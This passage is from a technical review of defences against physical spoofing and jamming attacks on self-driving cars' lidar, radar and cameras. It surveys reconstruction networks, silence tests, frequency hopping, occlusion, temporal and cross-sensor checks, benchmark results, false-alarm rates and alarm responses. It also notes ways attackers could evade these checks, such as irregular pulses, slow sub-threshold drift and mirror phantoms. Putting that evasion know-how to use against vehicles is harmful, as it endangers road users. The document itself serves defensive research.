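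One defence relies on a feature of many modern lidars, which fire several lasers at once and record the echoes with several receivers. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so all the receivers record the same pattern of false pulses. The real echoes differ because each laser hits a different part of the scene. If one laser hits a pedestrian at 30 metres and its neighbour hits a wall at 40 metres, the echoes arrive 67 nanoseconds apart, while the false pulses reach both receivers at the same time.

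The simplest way to use this difference is to subtract the average waveform from each waveform. This recovered less than half of the points, because it left traces of the attack and weakened real echoes. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to label each moment of a waveform as background, a real echo or an attack pulse. The software removes the attack pulses and takes the strongest remaining peak as the real echo.

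The team trained the network on recorded scenes with simulated attacks. In tests with at least four simultaneous lasers, it placed 83% to 90% of points within 50 centimetres of their true distance, compared with about 3% without the defence. With one laser at a time, it still recovered 68% to 73%, so the shape of the waveform also contains useful information.

The researchers then worked with a major supplier to build a lidar that could output full waveforms, and attacked it in real scenes. The table shows accuracy, on a standard scale from 0 to 100, for CenterPoint, the detector that performed best on the real scans.

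| Test | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, reconstructed scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack on nuScenes recordings | 73 | 0 | 59 |
| Real attack, lidar stationary | 67 | 0 | 69 |
| Real attack, driving scenes | Not measured | 0.2 | 63 |

The detector found 92% of the vehicles hidden by the attack in the stationary scenes and 73% in the driving scenes, where vehicles moved at up to 30.5 kilometres per hour. The team had no attack-free scans of the driving scenes, so the detector may have missed some of the other 27% even without an attack. The real tests covered 3,106 labelled vehicles. The published results don't show how well the method recovers pedestrians, who return fewer points.

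The method also needs data that lidars normally throw away. The network processed about 32 scans per second on an RTX 5090, a powerful graphics processor. That is fast enough for driving, but the processor adds cost and uses more power. A car could reduce the power use by running the network only when it detects jamming.

Performance also depends on the training data. A network trained on KITTI scans recovered 59% of points in nuScenes scans, compared with 86% for one trained on nuScenes. An attacker might also weaken the false pulses until they resemble real echoes. These weaker pulses would be harder to label but would hide the real echoes less reliably.

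### Lidar that measures frequency

Frequency-modulated lidar should be harder to jam, because its receiver can only measure foreign light that is very close in frequency to the lidar's own beam. At a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres, a laser that is off by 0.01 nanometres differs in frequency by about 1.25 gigahertz. The receiver's electronics can filter out a beat frequency that high, though a strong enough beam might still overload the detector.

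This resistance follows from the physics, but there is little experimental evidence of how well it withstands a deliberate attacker. Nonaka and colleagues say such lidars have some inherent robustness, but give no measurements of it. They also say that high cost limits the use of these lidars in cars. A device that shifted the lidar's own light and sent it back, as mmSpoof does with radar, would not have to match the frequency.

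### Listening during silence

A lidar or radar can also test for an attacker by briefly transmitting nothing. If it still receives a signal, the signal can't be an echo. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, develop this idea in a system called PyCRA, which they first presented in 2015. The sensor sends

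B(t) = u(t)A(t),

where A(t) is its normal signal and u(t) switches at random between 1 (transmit) and 0 (stay silent). An attacker who doesn't notice the silence keeps transmitting and is exposed. Even one who notices needs some time to stop.

The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, so PyCRA predicts how much of it should remain. It averages the squared difference between the measurement and this prediction over the silence, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold based on normal noise. In one example, the attacker's signal faded in 2 milliseconds and the sensor's own in 35, but PyCRA could still distinguish the attack from the predicted signal.

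The researchers tested PyCRA on the magnetic sensors that measure wheel speed and on radio tag readers. *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed in theory that PyCRA could be bypassed, and used cheap electronics to bypass it on a medical drop counter. Digital sensors read their input only at intervals, so an attacker who stops the false signal before the next reading can escape detection.

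The method might still be useful against simpler attacks on lidar. A lidar that randomly skipped one pulse in every hundred would lose 1% of its points, but it could detect an attacker who jams every measurement, because the jamming would also produce returns for the skipped pulses. Another car's lidar could occasionally produce such a return, so the sensor would have to look for repeated ones. A relay would go undetected by this silence test because it would have no pulse to copy, and mmSpoof would evade a radar's test for the same reason. The 2024 study's list of security features in commercial lidars does not include a silence test.

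### Changing the radar signal

An attacker who transmits copies of a radar's chirps must know when the next chirp will start and at what frequency. The survey *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025) describes defences that vary the waveform in ways known only to the radar. *BlueFMCW* (2020) proposes random frequency hopping to protect car radar from interference and spoofing.

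The radar can change frequency every frame or every chirp. Changing it only between frames leaves the radar vulnerable to the attack by Komissarov and Wool, which uses the first few chirps of a frame to synchronise with the rest. Changing it every chirp forces the attacker to guess each new frequency or transmit on every possible one.

Frequency hopping uses bandwidth that the radar could otherwise use to measure distance more precisely. Bazzi and colleagues note that it gives no protection if each chirp fills the whole available band. With a band of 4 gigahertz, a full-width chirp can separate objects 3.75 centimetres apart but leaves no room to hop. Chirps of 400 megahertz leave room for ten separate channels but can separate only objects at least 37.5 centimetres apart.

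In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for High-Resolution Automotive FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) try to recover some of that precision by combining chirps from different frequencies. Each radar chooses its own frequencies without central coordination, and one of their two methods learns from experience which choices work. One of the researchers works for the chipmaker NXP, so there is some industry interest. But they designed the methods for accidental interference between radars. An attacker could deliberately make some channels noisy to influence which frequencies an adaptive radar chooses next.

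Combining different chirps is also difficult because the radar measures speed from small phase changes between them. For a pedestrian 30 metres away, a frequency hop of 400 megahertz changes the echo's phase by 80 full turns. The radar has to correct for this, and an error of 1 centimetre in the pedestrian's estimated distance would leave a phase error of about 10 degrees. The 2025 survey lists this possible loss of consistency between chirps as a drawback of varying the waveform.

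Radars can also start each chirp at a random time, as they do in the highway traffic modelled in *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies* (2026). In the example from the radar section, a false chirp had to arrive within half a microsecond of the real one. If the start time varied randomly over 10 microseconds, a copy sent at a fixed time would meet that condition at most about one time in ten. The copies that met it would appear at random distances, so they would not add up to a steady object.

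However, the variation has to be large enough. *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (2023) cites earlier work showing that synchronisation methods can compensate for small timing errors.

mmSpoof returns the radar's own signal, so random start times and frequency hopping don't stop it. The false distance it creates depends on the frequency shift it applies and on how fast the chirp's frequency rises, so the radar would have to vary that rate as well. If the rate changed unpredictably by 10%, a phantom meant to appear 15 metres farther away would jump by about 1.5 metres.

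The evidence for these radar defences comes mainly from models of ordinary interference from other cars' radars. Those radars aren't designed to follow a hopping pattern, so success against them doesn't show how well a production radar would resist an attacker.

### Shutters and exposures

A camera can't mark the light it receives, but a global shutter would make a false signal harder to aim. The coloured stripes that changed how software read a traffic light depend on a rolling shutter, which exposes the image row by row. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) contrasts this design with a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once. With a global shutter, a flash would tint or brighten the whole image, so the attacker couldn't change only the traffic light. A strong enough flash could still blind the camera.

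However, a global shutter needs extra circuitry in each pixel. A cheaper option would be to vary when each frame starts. If rows start 20 microseconds apart, moving the start by 2 milliseconds shifts a stripe by 100 rows, which is easily enough to miss a traffic light. An attacker who predicted the next frame's timing from previous frames would then place the stripe at a different height each time. This would be only a partial defence, since Köhler and colleagues' stripes landed at random heights and still hid many objects.

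Newer sensors that capture the bright and dark parts of a scene at the same time may be the best protection against attacks on HDR cameras. Randomising frame times, another defence, would be harder to introduce because sensor fusion has to match each image with lidar and radar data from the same moment. At 50 kilometres per hour, an unrecorded shift of 10 milliseconds would misalign the camera and lidar data by about 14 centimetres.

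## Consistency checks that work against both routes

Most of the defences so far target a particular means of attack, such as a patch, a mirror or a false pulse. A consistency check instead compares the resulting detection with physics, earlier frames, context or other sensors, and raises an alarm if they conflict. If a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead on a road that was empty a tenth of a second earlier, the detection contradicts the earlier frame whether a laser or a projector caused it. One check can work against direct and indirect attacks, and even methods nobody has tried yet, but only if the false detection breaks the rule that the check tests.

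### Solid objects block light

A lidar beam that returns from 20 metres away has crossed those 20 metres without hitting anything. Each point therefore marks free space in front of it and hidden space behind it. Jiachen Sun's team used this fact in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* to build CARLO, which checks the cars that a lidar detector reports. The program divides the box around a car into cells 25 centimetres across and calculates

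f = free cells / all cells.

A box 4 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high contains about 690 cells. Beams stop at the near surface of a real car, so most of the cells are hidden and f is low. A phantom made of a few points lets most beams through, so f is high. In the team's data, the ranges of f for real cars and phantoms did not overlap, even when the detector placed the box slightly wrong.

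The calculation takes about 100 milliseconds per car, which is as long as a whole scan takes. CARLO therefore starts with a 5-millisecond test that measures what share of the points in the box's direction lie behind the box. Only doubtful cases then need the full calculation, so the average time falls to 8.5 milliseconds per car.

The team inserted phantom cars 5 to 8 metres ahead in KITTI scans. CARLO cut the strongest attack's success rate from more than 95% to below 9.5%, and the average success rate with CARLO over all attack strengths was about 5.5%. Retraining the detectors on phantom cars worked much less well. It lowered the success rate from 83.6% to 70.1% on one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% on another, and both became more than 10% worse at detecting the most difficult real cars.

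To get past CARLO, an adaptive attacker has to make f look normal. In CARLO's evaluation, an attack that tried to do this by computing phantoms with smaller boxes failed. But the attacker in that test could inject at most 200 points, and later attacks on the same lidar injected thousands. A false pulse that replaces an echo also removes the point behind the phantom, so a phantom that covered every beam would leave few free cells. Timing randomisation makes such a dense, well-formed phantom much harder to create, so there is good reason to use it with CARLO.

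CARLO missed every phantom in the recorded mirror attacks because each beam that hits the mirror ends on the reflected object, and none continues to the road behind the phantom. Solid objects that an attacker places near a car also pass CARLO's check, since they block light. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate defence against those objects.

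Shadow-Catcher, another occlusion check, tests the ground behind an object. If a lidar is 1.8 metres above a flat road, a solid object 1.5 metres high and 6 metres away hides the road out to

6 × 1.8 / (1.8 − 1.5) = 36 metres.

Points inside an object's shadow suggest that the object isn't solid. In tests on KITTI, Shadow-Catcher identified false shadows with more than 94% accuracy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

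An adaptive attacker therefore has to create both the object and a matching gap in the ground points. The aluminium mats described earlier can create such a gap without a laser. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues optimised the position and size of such false shadows, which misled several detectors in every simulated attack at distances of 11 to 21 metres.

Both occlusion checks need a detected object to test, so neither can find a pedestrian whom an attacker has hidden.

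### Smooth changes from scan to scan

A parked car keeps its shape and its place on the road as another car approaches it, while an injected car may jump, change shape or appear suddenly. To detect such changes, ADoPT measures how well groups of lidar points match from one scan to the next. It compares points rather than the detector's boxes because detectors often place boxes inaccurately around small or distant objects.

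In tests on nuScenes, ADoPT detected more than 85% of injected objects with a false-alarm rate below 10%. CARLO and an earlier temporal check had false-alarm rates 4.4 to 10.5 times higher, so CARLO's good results on KITTI may not carry over to other lidars and streets.

An adaptive attacker has to introduce the phantom far away and move it closer smoothly, with the right shape in every scan. This is difficult with a laser because the false pattern shifts between scans, but a mirror does this automatically because the reflection of a parked car stays in one place. ADoPT also failed to detect the mirror phantoms.

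Temporal checks can also expose hiding attacks. If a pedestrian disappears while nothing has moved in front of her, the car can treat her as still present. This works only if the car detected her before the attack began, and the long-range attack by Sato and colleagues might prevent that.

Jamming also leaves a regular pattern in the lidar's raw signal. Suzuki, Sato and colleagues use this signal to detect attacks in *From Lab to Road* (2025). Their laboratory, Yoshioka Lab (Keio CSG), explains one such method in its slides *LiDARセキュリティ最前線(2025年)* (2025). The software joins the signals from several measurements, subtracts the average and applies a Fourier transform. Evenly spaced attack pulses produce a strong peak at their repetition frequency, and the software raises an alarm if the peak exceeds a threshold.

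Raising the threshold reduced false alarms faster than it reduced correct detections, so the laboratory concludes that a well-chosen threshold can give many detections and few false alarms. Combining at least two measurements raised the detection rate by 5%. The method can run quickly, but it works only against direct attacks and needs raw data that most commercial lidars don't provide.

An attacker could weaken the peak by spacing the pulses irregularly. Yoshida and colleagues included irregular pulses in the simulated attacks they used to train their reconstruction network, because a defender might be able to predict regular ones.

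### Objects that move like what they are

If a patch makes a camera detector label a car as a pedestrian, the object still travels at 50 kilometres per hour and is wider than it is tall. PercepGuard checks for such contradictions. A neural network predicts each object's class from how its bounding box moves and changes size over several frames, and the software compares the prediction with the detector's label. The network also uses the self-driving car's own speed, because boxes grow faster when the car approaches objects quickly.

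PercepGuard detected 99% of adaptive attacks on recorded and simulated drives, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In physical tests with displayed and projected patches, it detected 96% on average. Changing only the label is no longer enough to pass the check, because an attacker also has to control the position and size of the box for many frames and match both to the car's speed.

Some false objects behave correctly without any effort from the attacker. A poster that a detector labels as a stop sign stands still beside the road, as a real stop sign does, so a behavioural check can't reject it. Such a check also can't test an object the detector never reported.

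### Agreement between sensors

A cross-sensor check compares the sensors' measurements before fusion combines them. If two sensors measure distances d₁ and d₂ to the same object, with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the software can calculate

z = |d₁ − d₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

With typical errors of 10 centimetres for the lidar and 30 for the radar, an alarm set at z = 3 triggers when their measurements differ by about 95 centimetres, far less than the 7 metres by which the earlier frustum attack moved a car. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of measurements would trigger the alarm even without an attack.

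Adding a camera does not by itself provide this check. LoGoNet, a detector in the *ATLAS* benchmark, uses images to enrich its lidar data but does not explicitly check whether the two agree. Phantoms injected only into the lidar data fooled it 37% of the time in the hardest test, compared with 32% for the lidar-only detector CenterPoint. To pass a proper cross-sensor check, an attacker must give every sensor the same false position and speed at the same time, or find an object that misleads them all.

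Inertial sensors are useful for comparison because they measure the car's acceleration and rotation without observing its surroundings. Neither a mirror nor a laser aimed at the lidar affects them. Nagata and colleagues, who developed the D-SLAMSpoof attack on lidar localisation, built a defence called ISD-SLAM around such sensors. It compares the car's movement according to the lidar with its movement according to dead reckoning, which adds up the motion measured by inertial sensors or the wheels. The software then calculates

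D = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂,

where E₁ is the error in direction, E₂ is the error in speed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. It needs both errors because a sideways drift barely changes the speed. If a car travels at 10 metres per second and false points add a sideways drift of 1 metre per second, the calculated direction changes by almost 6 degrees, but the speed changes by only 0.05 metres per second.

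Without the defence, D-SLAMSpoof caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of simulated trials, compared with 22.8% for the older stationary wall. ISD-SLAM detected 97% of attacks (recall), and 96% of its alarms were correct (precision). It also prevented the sudden growth in position error. The team carried out the attack with real equipment but tested the defence only in simulation.

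An adaptive attacker could keep the drift below the alarm threshold. If the threshold allowed a sideways error of 0.1 metres per second, the attacker could move the estimate by 29 centimetres, the limit that Nagata and colleagues cite for ordinary roads, in three seconds. They did not test such a slow attack, and they found it difficult to choose the best weights for an unknown route. Sound can also make some inertial sensors register false motion.

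### What lidar detectors accept today

*ATLAS*, released in June 2026, tests nine lidar detectors against simulated attacks. It uses 195 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset and either adds phantom cars or removes lidar points in the direction of real ones. Periods with and without an attack alternate, each lasting about 3.2 seconds. A phantom counts as successful if a predicted box overlaps it by at least 70%. A real car counts as hidden if no box overlaps it that closely, so, as in earlier studies, this can include a car that was detected but whose box is out of place.

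The table gives results for five of the detectors. The phantoms contained 500 to 1,000 points and stayed in a fixed place on the road. The last two columns differ in how many points the attack removed from the targeted area.

| Detector | Frames used | Phantom accepted | Car hidden, 98% of points removed | Car hidden, 90% of points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 32% | 95% | 77% |
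| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 37% | 93% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 45% | 84% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 54% | 82% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 50% | 79% | 50% |

The detectors that used more frames were better at finding hidden cars but also detected more phantoms. For most detectors, at least a fifth of the phantom detections had a confidence above 0.7, so raising the confidence threshold would not remove them.

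A detector can use several frames without checking them for consistency. When an attack removed 98% of the points, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47% of the targets after a single attacked frame and about 90% once all four frames were affected. When the first clean frame arrived, the miss rate dropped to about 15%, although the other three frames were still corrupted. The detector relies mostly on the newest frame, so it recovers quickly, but a sudden attack also affects it almost immediately.

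*ATLAS* suggests that a common training method may explain why better detectors accept more phantoms. Developers often copy cars from one recorded scan into another to give a network more examples. The copied cars can violate the occlusion rules that CARLO tests, so the network may learn to accept objects that could not physically produce those points.

The team added a memory module to one detector. The module uses neighbouring parts of the scan to predict which areas should be occupied, and filters out data that doesn't fit. With 90% of points removed over the widest area, the hiding rate fell from 86.8% to 82.3%. But in a test with 300 to 500 injected points, acceptance of phantoms rose from 24.4% to 30.2%. The team did not test CARLO, ADoPT or other separate checks, so the benchmark does not show how much those checks would help these newer detectors.

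### Thirty-six false alarms an hour

Suppose a check raises a false alarm in 0.1% of frames. At ten frames per second, a car would get 36 false alarms an hour. If the 0.1% applies to each object separately and there are 20 objects in view, it would get 720 an hour. A rate of 5% or 10% per object would produce at least one false alarm in most frames of a busy street.

Nearly all alarms would be false, because attacks are rare. If a car were attacked once in 10,000 hours of driving, 36 false alarms an hour would add up to 360,000 for each real attack.

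High precision in a test doesn't solve this problem. CARLO's precision was at least 99.5%, but the test scans contained many phantoms. Suppose a check catches 950 phantoms and wrongly rejects five real cars, which gives it a precision of 99.5%. On the same roads without an attacker, it would still reject the five real cars, and all of its alarms would be false. However, the real cars that CARLO rejected were all at least 40 metres away, so these errors would not have changed the self-driving car's immediate actions.

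Requiring several alarms in a row helps if the errors are independent. Two consecutive false alarms would then occur about once in 28 hours. But an unusual trailer or a glass wall can cause false alarms for as long as it stays in view. If each false alarm had a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, requiring five in a row would still leave about two false alarms an hour. It would also delay the response by half a second, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 7 metres.

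A more realistic target might be one false alarm in 1,000 hours, or one in 36 million frames. To show with 95% confidence that a check meets this target, a developer would need about 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm. Recorded driving datasets such as KITTI are far too small for this test.

### Responding to an alarm

The mildest response is to stop relying on one sensor. ISD-SLAM discards the position from the lidar, continues with dead reckoning and restarts lidar localisation after the attack. Dead reckoning is only a short-term substitute, because its errors accumulate. A heading error of half a degree puts the position off by 29 centimetres after 33 metres, a distance the car covers in less than three seconds at 50 kilometres per hour. If the lidar is jammed, the car could instead use the reconstruction method by Yoshida and colleagues to keep some of the lidar data.

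If the car ignores any sensor that looks faulty, an attacker can make a healthy lidar look faulty and then only has to fool the camera. Discarding a single suspicious object is also risky, because it may be a real pedestrian. It is safer to treat the object as a possible obstacle until another sensor clearly shows an empty road. If the alarm is about missing data, the planner should treat the affected area as unknown.

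Slowing down gives the car more time to resolve the disagreement. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 50 to 30 kilometres per hour cuts it from about 12 metres to about 4. But if the car slowed down for five seconds at each of 36 false alarms an hour, it would spend three minutes of every hour driving slowly. An attacker could cause the same delay, and repeated slowing might tempt the operator to make the check less sensitive.

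Stopping is appropriate if the car can no longer perceive the road well enough to continue, but it can also be what an appearing attack aims to cause. Sun's team warned that a phantom in front of a car waiting at traffic lights could keep it there and block the traffic behind. If the car stopped at every sign of interference, an attacker could stop it with crude jamming instead of a convincing phantom. A sudden stop could also cause a rear-end collision, as in the simulated mirror attacks.

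A graded response limits both dangers. The car can slow gently on a brief alarm, rely more on the unaffected sensors if the alarm continues, and pull over if those sensors can't detect enough of the road to drive safely. It should still brake hard if an unaffected sensor detects an imminent collision. Most studies of consistency checks don't examine what the car does after an alarm, so there is little evidence on how well such a policy would work against an attacker who knows it.

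The table shows where each family of defences acts. "Both" means that a defence can work against either route if the attack causes the kind of contradiction the defence tests for.

| Defence family | Route | Sensor | Place in the perception stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, hoods and shielding | Mainly direct; filters also block infrared patterns in the scene | Camera, lidar | Sensor hardware |
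| Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting | Direct | Lidar | Sensor, before it produces a point |
| Varying the transmitted waveform | Direct | Radar | Sensor, before detection |
| Raw-signal analysis and reconstruction | Direct | Lidar | Between the receiver and the point cloud |
| Adversarial training | Mainly indirect | Mainly camera | Detector |
| Certified masking | Indirect, for patches of limited size | Camera | Around the classifier or detector |
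| Mirror-reflection removal | Indirect | Lidar | Between the point cloud and the detector |
| Stored map | Both | Mainly camera | After detection, before planning |
| Occlusion and shadow checks | Mainly direct | Lidar | After detection |
| Temporal checks | Both | Lidar; the principle also applies to cameras and radar | Alongside detection and tracking |
| Behavioural checks | Both | Camera | After tracking |
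| Cross-sensor checks | Both, unless the attack misleads all the sensors consistently | Two or more sensors | Sensor fusion |
| Inertial checks | Both | Lidar, compared with inertial sensors or wheel rotation | Localisation, alongside the perception stack |
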